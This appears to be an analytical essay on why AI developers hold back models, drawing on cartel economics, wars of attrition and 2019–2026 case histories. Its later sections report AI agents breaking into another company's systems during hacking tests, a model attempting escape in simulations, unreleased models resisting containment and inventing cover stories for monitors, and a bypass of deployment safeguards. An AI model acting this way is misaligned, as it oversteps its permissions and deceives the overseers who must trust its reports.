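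Cartels that actually punished cheats were about four times as likely to break up on their own as those that did not. The threat of punishment may still be useful, since Levenstein and Suslow found it in essentially every cartel. Punishment was often a sign of a deeper dispute about the terms. When one producer of insulated pipes refused the terms that the industry leader ABB proposed, prices in major markets fell by 20 percent, though the firms kept meeting. Likewise, compensation may have been a sign of trust as well as a cause of stability.

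Monitoring had no significant effect on natural deaths, but members exchanged information to check on one another in about 80 percent of the cartels, which left few unmonitored cartels for comparison. Members of the insulated pipe cartel had auditors certify their sales, and cardboard producers sent their figures to a Zurich company that returned only industry totals. Using a trade association to help run the cartel cut the risk of a natural death by 78 percent, perhaps because it gave members a place to settle disputes. It also left written evidence and made the authorities about two and a half times as likely to end the cartel.

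Financial strain mattered here as well. A cartel was 3.4 times as likely to die naturally in a year when at least one member could not cover its interest payments. Changes in market interest rates had no significant effect, which suggests that one member in financial trouble threatens a cartel more than a general rise in borrowing costs does. But *Price-Fixing Hits Home*, Levenstein and Suslow's study of more than 500 American cartels, found that break-ups were more likely when inflation-adjusted interest rates were high, so general financial conditions may matter too.

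Only 30 of the 81 cartels are known to have ended naturally, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain, but historical records support their direction. In *Do Price Wars Facilitate Collusion?*, Levenstein used documents from the bromine cartel of 1885 to 1914 and found that its success depended on members' patience, what they could observe, and how they could reward or punish one another.

Cartels with more members were no more likely to break up on their own, even though each extra member is another that could cheat. But the data include only cartels that formed, and larger groups may have formed only where conditions were unusually favorable. This finding is therefore weak evidence that an agreement among many AI developers would be as stable as one between two.

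### Who leaves a shrinking market

When a market becomes too small for all its firms, the contest becomes about who leaves rather than who breaks ranks. The American bookseller Borders lost money from 2006 until it went bankrupt in 2011, yet between 2005 and 2009 it only cut its superstores from 528 to 511. Its main rival, Barnes & Noble, stood to gain many of Borders's customers.

*Exit* (Ghemawat and Nalebuff, 1985) showed that the largest firm, rather than the smallest, should leave such a contest first if all firms have the same cost per unit and each must either run at full capacity or close.

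To see why, suppose the number of ferry passengers is falling. Red has 400 seats per crossing and Blue has 200, and each seat costs $20 to provide. After t months, the fare that fills S hundred seats is 40 − 2S − t dollars. If both companies keep sailing, the fare falls below $20 after eight months. Red could break even until month twelve if it sailed alone. Blue alone could break even until month sixteen, because it has fewer seats to fill and can charge more for each.

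Red will certainly leave by month twelve. Blue knows this and can expect four profitable months afterwards, so it will accept losses until then. Red would therefore only lose money by staying after month eight, so it should leave as soon as sharing the route becomes unprofitable.

The result can fail to hold if the larger firm has lower costs. In this example, Red could outlast Blue only if it provided a seat for less than $16, a saving of more than a fifth. Ghemawat and Nalebuff's examples also suggest that the necessary cost advantage may be surprisingly large. If firms can shrink gradually, the larger one need not leave. Ghemawat and Nalebuff (1990) found in *The Devolution of Declining Industries* that it should cut its capacity first, until it is the same size as its smaller rivals.

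The evidence on how size affects exit is mixed. *Exit from Declining Industries* examined 30 chemical products and found that most of the firms that left were small, and that small plants were the most likely to close. But among plants of the same size, those owned by large firms with several plants were more likely to close.

If investment in AI fell sharply, the developer with the largest commitments might be the first that could no longer make money by racing. It could shrink instead of stopping, for instance by renting out some of its computers.

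In *Estimating a War of Attrition*, Takahashi (2015) measured how long such contests lasted among American movie theaters in the 1950s. Television was taking away their audiences, and a single-screen theater could not shrink, so it had to stay open or close. The 2013 version of the study covers 9,768 theaters in 2,606 counties from 1949 to 1955. Takahashi used theaters with no local competitor to estimate how television reduced demand, then used counties with several theaters to estimate how competition affected when theaters closed.

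Theaters closed an average of 2.7 years later than they would have if someone had chosen the closing dates to maximise their combined profits. In the median county, this delay cost them 4.9 percent of their profits.

But according to Takahashi, more than 96 percent of the delay would have occurred even if every theater had known its rivals' costs. A theater that was still profitable had no reason to close, although its rivals would have gained more from its closing than it would have lost. Theaters that stayed open at a loss, hoping a rival would close first, accounted for only about five weeks of the delay. So a market with too many firms is not necessarily in a war of attrition. AI developers might likewise keep racing mainly because they still benefit from it. If so, learning how long their rivals could hold out would do little to shorten the race.

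The wait for a rival to close was short partly because demand was falling. When Takahashi simulated the same markets with steady demand, the delay from private information rose from five weeks to more than a year. In counties with two theaters, it rose from eight weeks to 22 months. Demand for AI has been growing, so AI developers may have more reason than the theaters did to wait for a rival to give up. These estimates depend heavily on Takahashi's model, though, since nobody can observe when the theaters would have closed under other conditions.

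### How AI developers differ from cartels

The railroads could see from weekly prices that something was wrong, whereas AI developers may get no such signal while a rival trains a system in-house. Cartels in other industries also faced private prices, but a member that undercut the others usually had to sell to customers, who could reveal what they had paid. A developer that secretly breaks a pacing agreement need not have any customers for the new system until it is well ahead.

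Cartels could also recover from a breakdown. A railroad that cut its rates in March could raise them again in June, and its rivals would have lost only a few months of profit. Each firm had a reason to protect future cooperation because it expected to keep dealing with the same rivals. But if releasing one AI system gave a developer a lasting lead, its rivals' threat to retaliate would deter it less.

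Finally, a price war benefits customers and does not endanger the public. Among AI developers, fear of a shared disaster may support restraint even without a threat of retaliation, but the danger also makes a false alarm much more harmful. Suppose two developers followed the railroads' pattern and raced a fifth of the time, and racing carried a disaster hazard of 9 percent a year. Over ten years, the chance of disaster would be about 16 percent, even if neither ever cheated. If they raced all the time, it would be 59 percent. Retaliation would still be better than permanent racing, but developers would have much more reason than a cartel to investigate a suspected breach before responding.

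## What does holding back cost an AI developer?

A developer that holds back a finished system gives up the sales it would have made. It may also pay for idle computers, find it harder to raise money, and lose staff and some of its lead over rivals. Some of these losses fall on investors and employees who have no say in the decision.

### Lost sales and idle computers

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published detailed accounts in October 2026, when it filed to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year, 14 times as much as a year earlier, with $11.6 billion of it coming in the second quarter. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion.

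During a hold, customers could keep buying the older models, so a developer would mostly lose growth. Anthropic's slowdown gives some idea of how much money that could be. Its revenue grew by almost 150 percent between the first and second quarters, but by only 45 percent between the second and third. Mowshowitz thinks this was partly because people disliked several of its models while OpenAI had an impressive new one. If revenue had doubled in the third quarter, it would have been $6.4 billion higher. That is a very rough measure of what a weaker product costs, since such fast growth was bound to slow at some point.

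Large customers can leave within months. The US Department of War banned Anthropic in early 2026 after a dispute over military use of Claude. Fortune (2026) reported that by June, about three months after the ban, the department had moved at least two thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models. An ordinary customer would have less reason to move so quickly.

Computing is the largest expense. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on it in the third quarter, according to *Our latest work*, a list of findings from the research group Epoch AI. Tully counts $630 billion in Anthropic's contracts for future capacity, while Mowshowitz estimates its total commitments at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic cannot cancel 70 percent of the contracts in Tully's count, or $441 billion, so it would owe that money even if the computers stood idle. One supplier, SpaceX, also develops AI, so Anthropic would still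 be paying a rival during a hold.

Switching off a data center would save its owner little. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt data center at $38 billion and the running costs at $0.9 billion a year. If the owner spreads the up-front cost over five years, running costs are about a tenth of the annual total.

While computing power is scarce, a developer that holds back can still use the spare capacity to serve customers of its older models or to do research. This reduces what it loses by holding back, although the research may speed up work on a more powerful successor.

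### How quickly a held system loses value

A system is worth most to its developer while nobody else has anything as good. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, took to match the earlier scores of proprietary ones. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

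Other measures give a longer lag. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own capability index. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, put the lag at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests with secret questions. Developers can prepare for public tests, deliberately or not, so the three-month figure may understate how long a lead lasts in practical work.

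Open-weight rivals also compete on price. When Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in October, it cost half as much to use as Claude Opus 5.5 and scored 55 to Opus's 58 on one independent index (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. At a steady rate, the cost halves roughly every three months. The rate varies widely between tasks, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates ranging from about threefold to a thousandfold a year.

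A developer's own running costs fall too, so a 72 percent drop in cost does not mean a 72 percent drop in profit. But customers will not pay much extra for something they can soon get cheaply elsewhere. Epoch AI concluded from a similar trend that a company would struggle to keep a market advantage with a fixed level of capability.

All these figures are for released systems. Rivals may catch up partly by imitating released systems, in which case holding a system back also delays the rivals. If they catch up through their own research, the lead shrinks whether or not the developer releases anything.

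### The cost of a six-month hold

An example can show how much this matters. Suppose a developer has a finished system that it expects to replace after a year, and makes these assumptions:

- The system would add $1 billion a month to revenue until an equally good open-weight model appears, and $250 million a month after that.
- The developer has reserved computers to run the system, at $200 million a month, and cannot cancel them.
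- The older models sell equally well either way, and the developer does not discount income within the year.

If an equally capable open-weight model will appear in three months whether or not the developer holds back, releasing now would earn $3 billion in the first three months and $2.25 billion in the next nine. Releasing after a six-month hold would earn $250 million a month for the remaining six months, or $1.5 billion. The hold therefore costs $3.75 billion.

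If the makers of open-weight models can match the system only three months after its release, the developer still gets three months without a matching open-weight model once the hold ends. It then earns $3.75 billion instead of $5.25 billion, so the hold costs $1.5 billion. In either case, the developer could recover $1.2 billion by putting the reserved computers to another use worth what they cost.

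| When an equal open-weight model appears | Cost of the hold if the computers stand idle | Cost if they earn their keep elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| In three months, whatever happens | $3.75 billion | $2.55 billion |
| Three months after release | $1.5 billion | $0.3 billion |

Holding back the same system for the same length of time costs more than twelve times as much in the most expensive case as in the cheapest.

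Suppose two such developers are holding back with their computers idle, and each would gain $3 billion by deploying second instead of first. If outsiders are catching up on their own, waiting costs each developer $1 billion a month at first, and in the mixed equilibrium the restraint has a 14 percent chance of lasting three months. If outsiders can catch up only after a release, waiting costs $250 million a month, and the chance rises to 61 percent.

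In the first case, the cost of holding back drops to $250 million a month once the open-weight model appears, so the developer is under less pressure to deploy. But holding back also achieves less by then, because anyone can download a system with similar abilities.

### What investors and staff stand to lose

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, after a sale that raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026). Reuters' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* (2026) reported that they fell below the $83 offer price within days. Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) reported a price of about $76, 34 percent below the $115 peak, and found no clear reason for that day's fall. Other AI shares were also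 falling. An index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026).

When a company's share price drops, its shareholders, including employees who own shares, bear the loss. The company keeps the money it has already raised, but must issue more shares to raise a given amount in the future. To raise $20 billion, Anthropic would have to issue about 174 million shares at $115 each, but about 263 million at $76. A hold that disappointed investors could have the same effect.

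Mowshowitz expects Anthropic's founders to keep control of the company through a special class of share, which would make it hard for outside shareholders to force a release. Anthropic also warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The State of AI points out that a company is legally liable for such statements, which gives them more weight than a blog post. The warning may also make it easier for managers to later defend holding back a release.

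OpenAI chose not to list its shares in 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that "given everything happening with safety", it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public", and that the company had to be able to make decisions that were not obviously good for its shareholders. Safety was probably not the only reason. Ma (2026) notes in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* that OpenAI was already leaning towards a delay in June, after SpaceX's shares had risen following their debut and then tumbled. By waiting, OpenAI avoids some pressure from the stock market but has to raise money elsewhere.

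Once listed, a developer must also report its cash and spending regularly, so it can no longer pretend to rivals that it is richer or poorer than it is. If it has large reserves, this disclosure helps it in either contest, because rivals can see that they are unlikely to outlast it soon.

Losing staff could be expensive too. In May 2026, Epoch AI put annual revenue per employee at about $14 million for Anthropic and $6.5 million for OpenAI. These are averages, and the departure of one leading researcher could cost far more or less. Researchers who want to see their work in use may leave a company that holds it back, and those paid in shares may leave if the share price falls. But some leave because they think their company should hold back more. In September, a researcher resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly in building ever more capable systems.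 Restraint may therefore help a developer keep the people it needs for safety work.

### Why financial strain can work both ways

A developer that is short of money has a reason to quickly release a system it has been holding back, much as financially weak airlines were more likely to start price wars. But it might also welcome a shared pause in development, because training each new system is so expensive.

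Tully reports that Anthropic held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments before its shares went on sale. The money it raised in November brings that to about $200 billion, enough to pay for about five years of computing at the third quarter's rate, even without any revenue. But Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing fourfold a year. If that continued, the same money would last only about eighteen months.

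A shared pause in development could slow the growth in developers' spending while customers kept paying for existing systems. Under a shared hold on deployment, developers would already have paid to build new systems but would earn nothing from them. A company under financial strain might therefore sincerely support a pause in training and still be the first to break an agreement on releases.

Contracts that a developer cannot cancel make a pause in training less attractive, because much of the spending would continue during the pause. In a contest over who stops first, a developer's holding cost is the money it would save by stopping. A developer that has already promised to pay for its computers would save less, so its holding cost is lower and it will race for longer. In a contest over who deploys first, the payments are due whether or not the developer deploys, but they can use up its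 cash and force it to start selling its product sooner.

How rivals interpret a developer's call for a pause may depend on its finances. If the developer is struggling, rivals may keep racing because they think it is about to drop out. Anthropic had just raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion when it said in June 2026 that the world should have the option to pause frontier development (Buntz, 2026, *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development*). A shortage of money is therefore unlikely to explain that proposal, though a company can still want a pause partly to protect its lead.

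### Ways out of the contest

A developer that holds a system back from general release can still sell it to vetted users, keep it for its own staff or offer the public a weaker version. Each option brings some return during the wait and so reduces the holding cost. For example, if limited sales replaced 40 percent of the lost income, the average hold would last two thirds longer, provided the prize for deploying second stayed the same.

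Limiting a release to vetted users works only if nobody else gains access. The essay *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* describes how an unauthorised group reached one of Anthropic's restricted models on the day the company announced it, using a contractor's access to an outside vendor. Rivals may also treat giving a model to a large enough group of vetted customers as a release, and respond by releasing their own.

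A developer can benefit greatly from using a system internally. By June 2026, Anthropic's model was writing more than 80 percent of the code the company shipped. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as presenting a plan to have AI improve AI, and warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails. A developer with such a plan gives up less by keeping a system in-house, so it can hold back from deployment for longer. But the system can still be stolen or cause an accident inside the company, and rivals and regulators can't see how capable it is.

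A weaker public version can stop customers from leaving, but it lets rivals study part of the technology. Rivals may also be unable to tell whether the developer has conceded. If a rival believes the public version is the full system, it may release its own full system in reply.

A developer can also hand the decision to a government or an independent auditor. If the same authority decides for every rival, nobody has to be the first to give way, and a company can tell its investors that it had no choice. But a company loses customers to its rivals if the authority binds only that company. Either way, the developer gives up control of the terms. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend its two most powerful models, and the company sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against the export control. The essay *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* distinguishes such an order,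 which withdraws existing models, from a planned pause in building the next one.

Joining a rival would end a contest over who stops first, removing one competitor and giving the losing developer's investors a share in the winner. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project and start assisting it if that project shared its values, cared about safety and came close to building AGI first. The combined company might have enough of a lead to be careful, but it would also have more researchers and computers, which it could use to go faster.

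Finally, a developer can leave the frontier and sell cheaper systems or services based on other companies' models. The more it can earn this way, the sooner it will stop racing. If the two developers were holding back and one left, the other could no longer hope to learn from its rival's mistakes. It might then deploy at once, or decide that without a rival it had no need to take the risk.

### Release policies as exit clauses

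Some developers' policies on when to hold a system back also cover what they may do if a rival goes ahead. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed it to relax its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. First it had to confirm that this had happened, announce the change and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also had to keep its own safeguards stricter than the rival's. Google DeepMind was less specific, writing in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

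These clauses can discourage a rival from deploying first, because it can expect its lead to be short once the others follow. But they also mean that one careless release can weaken every developer's restraint. OpenAI's promise to remain stricter than the rival limits this effect, although a company could keep that promise by being only slightly stricter.

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing development if its models became too capable for it to keep safe. By October 2024, the policy also allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if another developer was about to pass the same danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. The reasoning was that Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk.

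On February 24, 2026, Anthropic removed the commitment to pause. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that the company would help nobody by stopping model training, and that one-sided commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. Under the revised policy, Anthropic would delay development only if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised to publish safety goals and report its progress towards them.

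Critics objected that the company had given up the only real restraint on its development. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* criticizes Anthropic for replacing a binding commitment with goals it grades itself against. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* rejects the charge of hypocrisy, because Anthropic had accepted real losses for another of its safety positions that spring. The paper's concern is who will have the authority to stop the next model once the company has public shareholders, and whether outsiders would notice if anyone used that authority.

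Kaplan's argument is strongest if developers are in a contest over who stops first, because a promise to stop gives rivals a reason to keep racing. The critics' case is stronger if developers face a coordination problem, because a firm promise from one could make restraint safer for all, and withdrawing it could make the others more suspicious.

In June, Anthropic offered to pause if its competitors at the frontier verifiably paused too. As Mowshowitz reads the October filing, the company will let outside evaluators work inside it whatever others do, but will likewise slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. Such an offer protects Anthropic from stopping alone, but it also means the company could keep going even if every rival had stopped, so long as none could prove it.

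## What have AI developers held back, and what ended each hold?

Since 2019, AI developers have held back several working systems that they considered risky. In most of the early cases, someone else released something similar, which ended the hold or left it with little purpose. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each ended a hold after judging that their safeguards were ready, though by then each had a rival selling a system nearly as good.

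A developer's actions after a rival deployed are often the best clue to whether its hold was part of a contest over who deploys first.

### Four early cases

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of plausible text. OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce fake news and spam or to impersonate others, so it published only a small version, with less than a tenth of the full model's 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model on November 5.

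Others could build such a model. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, said in June that he had made one and would publish it, then changed his mind after talking to OpenAI. Two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, built one with about $50,000 worth of computing and published it on August 22.

OpenAI held back its full GPT-2 model for another eleven weeks after a copy appeared in August, and said on releasing it that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. That timing fits its own description of the staged release as an experiment. In a preemption game, OpenAI would have hurried to publish before the copy appeared, and if it had only been waiting for somebody else to go first, it could have released the model in August. Waiting also cost it little, since it was not selling GPT-2.

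Google held back its chatbots for longer, and probably for more than one reason. In January 2020, its researchers described a chatbot called Meena but put off a public demonstration because of concerns about safety and bias. Google announced a successor, LaMDA, in May 2021 and began letting some members of the public try a limited version in August 2022. By then two of the researchers behind these chatbots, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had left to start their own chatbot company.

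OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Google announced its chatbot Bard in February 2023 and opened it to the public in the United States and Britain on March 21, about sixteen weeks after ChatGPT's release. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, writes that the race caught Google "flat-footed" even though it should have had a head start of years.

Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff in December 2022 that a mistake would hurt Google's reputation more than a start-up's. By that reasoning, Google could gain by letting a smaller company go first and take the criticism. Google also earned most of its money from search advertising, which a chatbot might undermine, so it could have had reason to wait even if the technology had been safe.

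Google had behaved as though it were in a waiting game, but once ChatGPT had millions of users, it found that going second was a disadvantage and hurried to catch up. Hurrying was also costly, as Google's parent company lost about $100 billion of its market value in a day in February 2023 after people noticed a factual error in an advertisement for Bard, Google's chatbot.

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, partly because it did not want to speed up AI progress. It released Claude on March 14, 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. Of the four early cases, this is the most like a contest over who deploys first, because Anthropic was willing to release after a rival but not before one. It gave up the chance to be first with a popular chatbot, although a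 company barely a year old might have struggled to serve millions of users.

Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in 2023 that OpenAI's leaders hurried to release ChatGPT after hearing rumours that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. Anthropic had not announced that it was holding Claude back, so OpenAI had no way of knowing. A hold cannot reassure rivals who don't know about it, and in this case rumours about Claude seem to have helped start the rush that Anthropic wanted to avoid.

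The fourth case is face search, which identifies a stranger from a photograph. Eric Schmidt, then Google's chairman, said in 2011 that the company had built such a tool and withheld it because people might misuse it. Facebook later made an app that let employees identify colleagues by pointing a phone at them, but did not offer it to the public.

A small start-up, Clearview AI, then collected about three billion photographs from the web without asking permission and sold a face-search tool to the police. When the New York Times revealed this in January 2020, the company said more than 600 law enforcement agencies had started using its product in the previous year.

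Google and Facebook did not respond by launching rival products. Facebook instead announced in November 2021 that it would delete the face data of more than a billion people. Legal risk may explain this better than principle, because Facebook had agreed to pay $650 million to settle a lawsuit under an Illinois privacy law. Neither company seems to have wanted to deploy even after another company had, which rules out a contest over who deploys first. The public lost much of the benefit of their restraint once a company with no reputation to protect went ahead.

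### The restricted release of Mythos

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced its Claude Mythos Preview model but did not release it to the public. The company said the model was so good at security research that the software industry needed time to prepare (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary*). The model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

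Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* sets out who could use Mythos. Eleven launch partners had access, including Apple, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, as did more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The launch partners also included Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which develop AI models themselves, so some of Anthropic's competitors could use Mythos before the public could.

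Participants were to use the model for defensive work, at $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. It therefore paid for part of the hold and also gave up sales to everyone else.

Unlike the earlier holds, this one gave the partners a task they could complete while it lasted, fixing flaws. Every flaw they fixed before attackers had a similar model was a gain, but the head start lasted only until rivals caught up.

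OpenAI responded within a week. On April 14, it announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of an existing model that refused fewer requests from people doing security work. Willison (2026) took it to be OpenAI's answer to Mythos. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders*, OpenAI offered access to thousands of verified defenders, far more than Anthropic had admitted. OpenAI competed on access because it did not yet have a model as powerful as Mythos.

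By May 7, security tests suggested that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had nearly caught up with Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting software bugs, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). Mythos scored slightly higher on one major test. OpenAI gave a version with fewer guardrails only to vetted defenders of critical infrastructure, so both companies were now restricting their strongest hacking tools.

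On June 2, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, covering industries such as power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and the bottleneck was now checking and fixing them. Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models of this class within six to twelve months, perhaps without safeguards. It wrote that it had not yet developed the safeguards a general release would need and that, as far as it knew, no one else had either.

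One week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, having judged its new safeguards strong enough. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released the same day to its existing partners. In the public version, separate AI systems called classifiers screen for requests about hacking, biology or chemistry and pass them to an older, weaker model. They also screen for attempts to copy Fable's abilities into a competing model. At first, the classifiers intervened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions.

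After nine weeks, Anthropic ended its hold on Mythos-level abilities for most uses but kept it for the most dangerous ones. Anthropic priced both new models at 40 percent of what Mythos Preview had cost, or $10 for a million tokens of input and $50 for a million of output. To get access, business customers had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days to check for misuse.

Anthropic described the safeguards as undeveloped on June 2 and ready on June 9. It cannot have built them in a week. The company later wrote that it had doubled the number of people working on them in the month before the launch, and that outside testers, including the American and British governments, had spent weeks trying to break them. The June 2 statement probably meant that the work was unfinished, but a rival that had used it to predict how long Anthropic would wait would still have been badly wrong.

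Anthropic's launch announcement suggests that the company was in a hurry. It wrote that it wanted to release Fable as soon as it safely could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". A developer hoping for a rival to go first would have used unfinished safeguards as a reason to wait. Anthropic instead accepted that it would annoy some customers in order to release sooner. The hold began as an attempt to give defenders a head start, which is neither kind of contest, and ended more like a preemption game. But this is an outsider's judgement about motives, and the safeguards may simply have become good enough in June.

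### When the government imposed a hold

Three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to it and Mythos 5. A US official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

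The government had learned that researchers at Amazon, one of the launch partners, had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the same standard would halt almost all new releases if applied to every developer. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could also reproduce the one working attack in the Amazon report.

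On June 26, the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after nineteen days offline. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also interrupted harmless coding work more often.

Anthropic had no choice about this hold and its rivals could keep selling, so it was not a contest between developers. But it may have changed later contests, because the first company to put a model of this kind on general sale lost access to its own product for almost three weeks. Any company that expects similar treatment has more reason to let a rival release first.

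### The lull of August 2026

By mid-August, the race seemed to have slowed. Siegler compared this to a yellow flag in motor racing, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake, but noted that the AI companies had no formal agreement.

The clearest case was OpenAI's hold on its next model, Astra. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. In response, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to make its research systems more secure. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the highest danger level in its own framework. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that did not meet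 stricter security rules.

Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called the Astra delay possibly the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model because of its hacking abilities. OpenAI said from the start that it would release Astra eventually.

Holding back set back OpenAI's research, apart from any lost sales. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026, the company reported "great cost and delays" to that research. Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, was still on hold. Monitoring its models took about 20 percent as much computing power as the monitored models themselves used.

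OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached the highest danger level and argued that its safeguards were now sufficient. In a simulated hacking test without the usual protections, the previous model had tried to break into surrounding systems 56 percent of the time, while Astra never tried. OpenAI began the phased release on September 3, as Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported. A limited set of organisations got access first, and paying ChatGPT users were to follow within days. Willison (2026) noted that Astra would cost developers the same as Fable 5.

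Anthropic also held back a model. Its August risk report revealed an internal system, Model 2, that was slightly more capable than Mythos 5, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic自曝“私藏核武器”，Model 2比Mythos 5更强* (2026). Anthropic had no current plans to release Model 2 but used it heavily for coding and generating data. On a test made from the company's real research tasks, Model 2 succeeded 62.8 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for the company's human researchers. Anthropic may have seen little point in selling a model only slightly better than Mythos 5.

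Siegler lists several explanations for the lull:

- The companies were frightened by what their newest models could do.
- The White House was planning to vet frontier models before release.
- The companies wanted to cut their spending before listing their shares.
- They were running out of computing power.
- They wanted to pull up the drawbridge against newer competitors.

Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, argued that developers had added overly aggressive classifiers to placate regulators, according to *Anthropic和OpenAI，模型越强越“不敢发布”* from the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻. He said they were still using their newest models internally to build the next ones, so the gap between public and internal systems was growing.

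The safety explanation has the most specific support in OpenAI's case, because the company described a real break-in, a failed danger threshold and a training run that it stopped and restarted. But almost all of that evidence comes from OpenAI itself, and some of the delay was ordinary engineering work. Saving money before a share listing is a weaker explanation, because OpenAI had been leaning towards postponing its listing since June. Patel's explanation fits Anthropic better, which had tightened its classifiers to get Fable 5 back on sale.

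The two companies were probably not waiting for each other. If they had been, one release should have prompted the other. *How to Use Claude Mythos*, on the personal website mythos.one, dates the general release of Anthropic's next model, Fable 5.1, to September 1, two days before Astra. That is too close for either release to have been a response to the other, unless one company already knew the other's plans. OpenAI was also unlikely to be waiting for Anthropic to go first, since Fable 5 had been back on sale since July.

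OpenAI was under pressure to move faster. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) judged that OpenAI's releases had fallen behind the pace of its rivals and of open-weight developers. Anthropic soon came under pressure too. On September 19, The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026) reported that the company was considering a new release to counter Astra's momentum, just after its chief executive had called for an industry-wide slowdown. The August hold therefore looks like a safety delay within a preemption game. It also may not have slowed releases much, since only two months passed between Fable 5's return and Fable 5.1.

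### Unreleased models in November 2026

By November, Anthropic and OpenAI were debating internally whether they could release their strongest models at all. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with those debates. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and many employees no longer believed anyone could release them safely. In internal tests, the models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control, and some had hidden their reasoning or invented a cover story for the people monitoring them.

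Some insiders thought these problems could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Several feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. In Mills's account, neither spokesperson denied that such models existed, but neither named one or gave a date for a decision.

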